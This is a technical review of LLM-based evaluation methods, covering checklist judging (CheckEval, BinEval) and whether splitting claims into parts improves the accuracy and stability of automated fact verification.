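Since 2022, developers have trained most chatbots to follow instructions. According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, this taught models to answer questions without worked examples to imitate. Early evidence from *Ask Me Anything* suggests that such models need the question format much less. Across seven tasks, the format raised accuracy by an average of 11 to 12 points in three families of models that only continued text, but by 2.9 points in T0, which was trained on tasks phrased as prompts.

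Ordinary prompts sometimes worked better for T0. A weighted vote over ten prompts like those used in its training scored 69.7% on RTE and 60.7% on CommitmentBank, compared with 59.2% and 50.0% for the question method. Arora and colleagues suspect that T0's training weakened its ability to learn from worked examples. Like GPT-J, T0 is old and small, but GPT-J's 61-point gain is a poor guide to current verifiers because they can follow a plain instruction to choose between two labels.

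### CheckEval and agreement between models

CheckEval scores summaries and chatbot replies on qualities such as coherence and factual consistency. Its main baseline, G-Eval, prompts a model for a single rating, often from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues argue that such ratings vary between models because each quality covers several criteria and the difference between a 3 and a 4 is unclear.

To build a checklist, people split each quality into narrower ones and write a yes-or-no question for each. GPT-4o then adds variations and more specific questions, and removes any that are redundant or off topic. For the factual consistency of summaries, this turned three questions, including "Does the summary avoid introducing information not present in the original source?", into 29. The judging model answers several questions per request, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

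Lee and colleagues tested nine open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters and three versions of GPT-4. The 0.45 rise matches the average increase in Krippendorff's alpha over G-Eval across all the groups of models they compared on two datasets. Fleiss' kappa for the same groups rose by only about 0.23.

Kappa and alpha should be almost identical when every model gives every item one of two labels. They are for CheckEval, but not for G-Eval. When three large models judged whether chatbot replies used a given fact, a task with two labels, G-Eval's kappa was 0.73 and its alpha was 0.003. The calculation of G-Eval's alpha probably contains an error, so kappa is the safer measure.

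Some of the remaining gain comes from replacing a five-point scale with two labels, which claim verifiers already use. Lee and colleagues tested this by counting G-Eval's ratings of 4 and 5 as "yes" and lower ratings as "no". The table compares kappa before and after the switch to checklists, including tasks where G-Eval already used two labels. QAGS, which tests whether news summaries are faithful to their articles, is the closest task to claim verification.

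| Task and G-Eval's output | All 12 models: G-Eval → CheckEval | Three large open models: G-Eval → CheckEval |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval summaries, ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.19 → 0.48 | 0.16 → 0.67 |
| SummEval summaries, ratings converted to yes or no | 0.28 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.67 |
| QAGS, CNN summaries, two labels | 0.36 → 0.41 | 0.33 → 0.64 |
| QAGS, XSum summaries, two labels | 0.29 → 0.34 | 0.38 → 0.52 |
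| Use of a given fact in chatbot replies, two labels | 0.44 → 0.40 | 0.73 → 0.63 |

For the large models, converting the ratings closed more than half the gap on SummEval. Checklists still helped these models considerably on QAGS, so Lee and colleagues are right that the output format doesn't explain everything. But across all 12 models, the gain on QAGS was only 0.05, and agreement fell on the chatbot task.

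Even these comparisons may favor checklists. CheckEval's kappa appears to measure how often the models agree on individual questions, corrected for chance. If every model answers "yes" to an easy question and "no" to a hard one for every summary, kappa is perfect, even though the answers don't distinguish one summary from another.

The reported fall in score variance also refers to variation between models. Lee and colleagues correlated each model's scores with human ratings, then measured how much that correlation varied across the 12 models. On SummEval, the standard deviation fell from 0.10 to 0.04, mainly because the weakest results improved. Mistral-Small's correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.45, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. Questions similarly narrowed the spread in claim verification by helping the weaker templates most.

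All the main tests used a temperature of zero, a fixed seed and one response per item, so they don't measure run-to-run variance. Lee and colleagues also didn't paraphrase the prompt or the questions, but they did change which questions were on the list. Leaving out the questions that GPT-4o had added lowered the average correlation with human ratings on SummEval from 0.48 to 0.46, and skipping the filter made no difference. The average correlation therefore doesn't depend much on the exact list, but individual judgments could still have changed.

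### Later checklist methods

*Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (Nguyen and Ghose, 2026) ran CheckEval-style checklists on SummEval five times with each of four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, similarity between runs of the same model rose from 0.97 with ordinary ratings to 0.98 with the paper's checklist method, and similarity between different models rose from 0.84 to 0.96. On the original five-point scale, the average gap fell from 0.12 to 0.08 points between runs and from 0.64 to 0.16 points between models.

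However, Nguyen and Ghose passed the checklist answers through a statistical model they had trained to predict average human ratings. Such a model can bring scores closer together by avoiding extreme predictions, and one that gave every summary the same score would be perfectly consistent. They report no agreement figures for the checklist alone, and on coherence it was less accurate than ordinary ratings. They acknowledge that their closeness scores don't correct for chance, and they didn't test rewording.

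*Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) introduces BinEval, which automates more of the process. An LLM turns the task instructions into a list of requirements and each requirement into yes-or-no questions. A model then answers every question independently, and the score is again the share of "yes" answers. Cho and colleagues report how well the scores match human ratings, how they are distributed and whether the answers help improve prompts. None of these results measures stability across wordings or runs.

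NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a detailed blog post about BinEval, likewise describes no such test and suggests only that averaging several answers "may reduce noise". Because an LLM writes BinEval's questions, a useful test would generate them several times and count how many judgments change.

### What carries over to claim verification

Averaging many answers is harder to apply to claims than to summaries. If the answer to one of CheckEval's 29 consistency questions changes, the score moves by only about 3 percentage points. But a claim with one false detail is unsupported, even if it passes the other 28 questions. Requiring all 29 answers to be "yes" would catch that detail, but even if each answer were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, it would also reject about a quarter of fully supported claims.

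The fixed checklist is a more promising idea to borrow. Roy Dipta and Ferraro's method generates new questions for each claim, so nobody can review them all in advance. A developer could instead ask the same questions about every claim, such as whether the names, dates and numbers match the evidence and whether the claim is more certain than its source. People could check this list once for false premises, and it wouldn't change between runs. It would define support in more detail, so it would probably help a vague template more than a clear one. The QAGS results suggest it might also make large models agree more often.

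Such a list doesn't have to add many requests, because the questions can be asked together. In a pilot test, Lee and colleagues found no noticeable difference between this and asking them one at a time. By contrast, *SESSE* (2026) has an LLM compare two answers through many sub-questions and needs about 282 requests per example. With capable models, its accuracy wasn't significantly different from that of a single overall judgment.

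Keeping the overall judgment may also help with claims that leave something out. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring rubrics, cites a finding that judges using a detailed rubric to reach one overall judgment did better than judges that checked each item separately when completeness mattered. Checking items separately can make omissions harder to notice. A developer who tries a fixed checklist should therefore first put the whole list in one prompt and ask for a single verdict.

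## Studies of whether splitting a claim improves accuracy

Most studies of claim decomposition measure accuracy, not stability. They are still relevant to whether questions make verdicts more stable, because splitting a claim adds steps, and each step can introduce errors and sensitivity to wording. Roy Dipta and Ferraro never varied their question-writing prompts, but some of the studies below varied how a model splits the claim, and accuracy often changed by several points.

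### How errors multiply

The earlier example of four checks extends to any number of parts. If a verifier accepts a claim only when all $n$ parts pass, and judges each part correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, it accepts a supported claim with probability $q^n$. It accepts a claim with exactly one unsupported part with probability $q^{n-1}(1-q)$. The table shows these probabilities for $q = 0.95$.

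| Parts | Supported claims accepted | Claims with one unsupported part rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 81% | 96% | 89% |
| 8 | 66% | 97% | 81% |

With four parts, splitting would help this verifier only if its balanced accuracy on whole claims were below 89%. A verifier that judged each part correctly 99% of the time would reach a balanced accuracy of 97.5% with the same four parts, so small improvements on single parts can produce larger improvements on the whole claim.

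A verifier's errors on different parts of a claim are probably not independent, because the same model reads the same document each time. Suppose the verifier accepts each supported part 95% of the time. If all its errors were independent, a supported claim with four parts would pass 81% of the time. If it instead misread the document 3% of the time and then rejected every part, with its other errors independent, the claim would pass 89% of the time. If all its errors occurred together, the claim would pass 95% of the time, the same as if it had not been split.

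When the questions only guide the model, it makes a single judgment, which also avoids the multiplication. But the questions can still leave out or distort part of the claim.

### Errors made while splitting

The arithmetic assumes that the parts add up to the original claim. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, examined cases in which a verifier was right about the whole input and wrong after splitting. They found four kinds of error:

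- Omission: a claim stated that France cancelled Pakistani citizens' visas because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron. The parts kept the cancellations and dropped the reason.
- Ambiguity: a sentence about the discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium produced the part "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", which doesn't identify the bacterium.
- Over-decomposition: a chatbot's answer about a fighter jet produced trivial parts such as "I am an AI language model."
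- Altered meaning: a claim that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund became four statements that they did not.

The last error would defeat even a perfect verifier. All four statements are true, so the false claim would pass.

Different prompts led to different errors. The prompt from FActScore, a method for scoring long chatbot answers, asks for the smallest possible facts and tended to split too far. The prompt from VeriScore, which extracts only checkable statements, more often left out context. (GPT-4o classified these errors, and agreed with human judgments on 83% of a sample of 100.)

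When Hu and colleagues had a model check for these errors and revise the parts, balanced accuracy rose in all six tests, by up to 9 points. But it was only 0.1 to 3.0 points higher than with the unsplit input. The revision prompt also let the model leave the input whole. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from undoing unnecessary splits.

### Complex claims and weaker verifiers

Hu and colleagues compared three decomposition prompts on two sets of short claims and two sets of longer chatbot responses. They tested three verifiers: the small specialized model AlignScore, the stronger specialized model Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, and GPT-4o-mini. Splitting raised balanced accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons for AlignScore, but in only 3 of 12 for MiniCheck and 3 of 9 for GPT-4o-mini. AlignScore had the most room to improve, since it scored between 50% and 55% on whole inputs. On WiCE, MiniCheck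 scored 80% on whole claims and between 71% and 77% on split ones.

They explain this as a trade-off between easier judgments and added noise. If $A(k)$ is accuracy on inputs of complexity $k$, the gain from splitting is

$$\Delta = A(k_d)(1-E) - A(k_o)(1-e_r)$$

where $k_o$ is the complexity of the original input and $k_d$ that of its parts. The term $e_r$ is the error from searching for evidence once, and $E$ combines the errors from splitting and from searching for each part. Suppose $e_r$ is 5%. A weak verifier that is right about 70% of whole claims and 90% of parts gains from splitting as long as $E$ is below 26%. For a strong verifier with accuracies of 88% and 92%, the limit is 9%. Hu and colleagues didn't measure these errors separately, and the formula treats accuracy on a part as if it were accuracy on the whole claim. It explains the pattern without predicting how large the gain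 will be.

Their best evidence on complexity comes from 3,000 inputs made by joining one to nine single-sentence claims. GPT-4o split each input into a set number of parts. For one-sentence inputs, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For five-sentence inputs, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four parts, then fell to 0.79 with nine. They suggest using no more parts than the input has sentences, which means leaving a single-sentence claim whole.

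In a second test of complexity, Hu and colleagues lengthened the WiCE claims by adding the sentences that came before them on Wikipedia. Splitting these longer claims raised MiniCheck's score by up to 1 point. This test is less convincing because they kept the original labels without checking whether the evidence supported the added sentences.

In an earlier study with fixed evidence, Tang and colleagues (2024) also found that splitting claims helped a strong model little. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and doubled the cost.

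### How the rule for combining answers changes the verdict

Splitting can make one verifier stricter and another more lenient. The table shows this for FELM, a set of 184 ChatGPT responses. Each cell gives recall on supported responses, then on unsupported ones, in percent.

| Decomposition prompt | Average number of parts | GPT-4o-mini | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 79 / 52 | 38 / 75 |
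| VeriScore | 5.1 | 69 / 66 | 77 / 41 |
| WiCE | 5.4 | 61 / 68 | 79 / 39 |
| FActScore | 8.7 | 47 / 68 | 81 / 32 |

The shift was even larger on BINGCHAT, a set of long responses from Microsoft's chatbot. The FActScore prompt split each response into 58 parts on average. GPT-4o-mini's recall on supported responses fell from 84% to 17%, while MiniCheck's rose from 23% to 87%. Balanced accuracy was about 50%, or chance level, for both.

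The way the program combined scores probably contributed to this. Each part received a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and the program accepted the response if the harmonic mean was above 0.5:

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/s_i}$$

Suppose one part scores 0.05 and the rest score 0.95. With four parts, $H$ is 0.17 and the response fails. With 23 parts, $H$ is 0.53 and the response passes, even though the verifier firmly rejected one part. If the rejected part scored 0.001 instead, the response would fail in both cases. The rule is therefore stricter for a verifier that gives extreme scores than for one that gives moderate scores.

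The verifiers also used the evidence differently. MiniCheck compared each part with each search result and kept the highest score, so a short part could pass based on a single result. GPT-4o-mini assessed each part using all of its search results together.

### Whether each part has its own evidence

A verifier might do better if it received only the evidence relevant to each part of a claim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this on PHEMEPlus, which pairs rumors from Twitter with news articles. They selected 399 complex claims, which an LLM split into parts. Annotators checked and labeled each part and marked the relevant passages. Qwen3-14B then judged whether each claim was true or false. Macro-F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

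| What the model received | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, all the evidence | 0.564 | 60.7% |
| Parts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 | 62.6% |
| Parts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 | 62.2% |
| Parts with their correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated | 0.587 | 61.2% |
| Parts with their correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 | 65.6% |

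The reported gain of 0.0625 is the difference between the first and last rows. The model achieved it only when given the correct verdict on every part, which a real verifier wouldn't have. Without those verdicts, giving each part its own evidence lowered macro-F1 and slightly raised balanced accuracy. Repeating all the evidence did a little better on both measures. The results therefore don't show that matching evidence to parts is enough to make splitting worthwhile.

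When Qwen3-14B supplied its own verdicts on the parts, macro-F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. These figures come from a smaller test set, so they aren't directly comparable with the table, but the gap suggests that wrong verdicts on parts lower the score less when the evidence is matched.

Akhter and colleagues also argue that answering "unverified" about part of a claim is safer than guessing wrongly. Their evidence for this is weak because a second model that answered "unverified" more than twice as often led to similar final scores, and those scores varied widely between runs.

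On MMM-Fact, where each claim has six to ten sources, splitting claims lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. The model received the parts of each claim without verdicts on them, and with all the evidence repeated for each part. The same setup produced a small gain on PHEMEPlus and a small, statistically insignificant loss on COVID-Fact. Nobody had matched evidence to parts in MMM-Fact, so it is unknown whether matching would have prevented the loss.

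### Yes/no questions about numerical claims

In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham and colleagues (2025) tested yes/no questions on the numerical claims in QuanTemp. Llama 3.1 8B generated ten chains of reasoning for each claim, each ending in a verdict. The final verdict came from a majority vote or from a separate model trained to pick the best reasoning. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Method | True | False | Conflicting | Macro-F1 |
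|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no questions | 34.9 | 68.6 | 35.1 | 46.2 |
| Majority vote, with questions | 37.5 | 69.3 | 32.3 | 46.4 |
| Trained selector, no questions | 44.2 | 75.3 | 40.3 | 53.2 |
| Trained selector, with questions | 43.8 | 76.3 | 35.2 | 51.8 |

Questions left the macro-F1 score almost unchanged with voting and lowered it by 1.5 points with the selector. Both methods' scores fell most on "conflicting" claims, which are often partly right. The drop might be smaller for a verifier with two labels, since it wouldn't have to distinguish "conflicting" from "false".

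Chungkham and colleagues blame "reasoning drift", in which a model moves away from correct reasoning because it misreads a detail or focuses on something unimportant. In one example, the claim was that Kenyans abroad sent home more than 400 billion shillings. One source supported this and another gave an equivalent amount in dollars, but the model treated the two figures as conflicting. Questions about side issues could cause similar mistakes.

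They also conclude that sampling several lines of reasoning makes questions redundant, because the samples already cover different aspects of the claim. This is plausible, but they used ten samples in every comparison. To support the conclusion, they would also need to show that questions help when the model answers only once.

### CREDENCE and its gains

In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) report that splitting claims improved accuracy on all five datasets they tested. Their system checks that the parts keep every name, date and number from the original claim, and repairs those that don't. A version of Qwen3-8B trained for verification then judges each part. The table compares this method with judging whole claims and with using a FActScore-style prompt, all with the same verifier.

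| Dataset | Whole claim | CREDENCE | FActScore-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

Two SciFact claims illustrate how splitting can help. Both state that a gene variant increases two processes in nerve cells, but one adds that the variant delays the cells' degeneration and the other that the variant causes it. The verifier accepted both claims when it judged them whole. When the claims were split, it judged the statement about degeneration separately and rejected the version with "causes".

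This can't explain most of the 26-point gain on SciFact unless many claims combine statements in other ways. Tran and colleagues found that only 12% of the claims join separate statements with a conjunction, so splitting those claims could have raised accuracy by at most 12 points. On whole claims, the verifier also scored below the 66% that a program would get by always answering "refute".

The rule for combining verdicts on the parts of a claim may explain some of the remaining gain. Tran and colleagues describe it in one place as a majority vote and in another as refuting a claim if any part fails. The second rule would make the verifier refute more claims, which helps on a dataset where two-thirds of the claims are false. Recall on each class would show how much of the gain came from this stricter rule.

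The results on simple claims are easier to interpret. CREDENCE made almost no difference on FEVER, as was the case for question-based prompting in the direct test, while the FActScore-style prompt lost 9 points. Tran and colleagues give examples of that prompt losing information, such as dropping "1,000" from "1,000 years". Careful splitting can avoid some of the harm that a poor split causes.

### Training a model to split claims

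Researchers can train the splitting step to suit a particular verifier instead of writing a better prompt. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that verifiers differ in how many facts a statement should contain for them to judge it most confidently. With retrieved evidence, Llama-3-8B was most confident about statements containing one fact, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about statements containing four. They trained a small network to decide whether an LLM should split each statement further, and rewarded the network when the verifier became more confident.

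On two-fact and four-fact claims from the search engine Perplexity, this method was on average 12 points more accurate than other decomposition methods. But on four-fact claims from ChatGPT, it was less accurate than all four alternatives under each of three verification prompts, although the verifier was more confident. Lu and colleagues suggest that the ChatGPT claims were too hard for the verifier.

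A change in strictness is another likely cause. A claim was accepted only if every part passed. With one verification prompt, all four alternatives scored exactly 83.5% on the ChatGPT claims, probably because they rejected every claim and 83.5% of the claims were false. Three of the four all scored 39.2% on the matching Perplexity claims, which suggests that most of those were true. A method that accepts more claims would then gain accuracy on the Perplexity claims and lose it on the ChatGPT claims, without being any better at telling true claims from false ones.

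A later test of the same method fits this explanation. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, found that the method barely split most BINGCHAT responses. The verifier accepted 94% of the supported responses but rejected only 8% of the unsupported ones.

Magomere and colleagues instead trained Llama-3.1-8B to split claims into parts. The model first learned to imitate a much larger model, then received rewards when the verifier reached the correct verdict and when the parts satisfied a quality checklist. Its average macro-F1 across six test sets was 71.8%, compared with 69.2% before training and 65.5% with the FActScore prompt. When paired with a verifier that wasn't used in training, it had higher balanced accuracy than the untrained model on four of the six sets.

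The checklist seems to matter. Training the model without the checklist or the imitation stage lowered macro-F1 on FELM from 68.6% to between 59% and 65%. Rewarding the model only for correct verdicts taught it to split claims less, which worked on data like its training set but not on FELM.

These comparisons test ways of splitting against each other, not against leaving claims whole. Hu and colleagues' results allow a rough check, since they used the same verifier and a similar search procedure on two of the datasets. On FELM, balanced accuracy was 56.8% for whole responses and 56.4% with the trained model. On BINGCHAT, it was 52.2% for whole responses and 55.5% with the trained model. Training may produce better splits than prompting, but it's much less clear that using those splits is better than not splitting at all.

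### How stable is the splitting step?

Across Hu and colleagues' 11 combinations of dataset and verifier, balanced accuracy differed by an average of 4.5 points between the best and worst of the three decomposition prompts. In Roy Dipta and Ferraro's experiment, the average spread between verdict templates without questions was 5.5 points. The datasets and models differ, but choosing a decomposition prompt could plausibly introduce about as much variation as question-based prompting is meant to remove.

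That 4.5-point spread reflects more than wording, because the prompts ask for different kinds of parts, and different parts lead to different search results. The model that writes the parts can also affect the score. With the VeriScore prompt on FELM, GPT-4o-mini as the verifier scored 67.3% when it wrote the parts itself and 62.5% when Llama-3.1-8B wrote them. It scored 65.3% on whole responses, so splitting appeared to help when GPT-4o-mini wrote the parts and to hurt when Llama-3.1-8B did.

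Hu and colleagues set the temperature to zero and don't report repeated runs, but Akhter and colleagues report variation across runs. When the parts came without verdicts, the standard deviation of macro-F1 was slightly lower with splitting on all three datasets, for example 0.016 instead of 0.025 on COVID-Fact. With three to six runs per condition, these differences could easily be due to chance. On PHEMEPlus, the model also received the same human-checked parts in every run, so those figures exclude any variation from having an LLM split the claim again.
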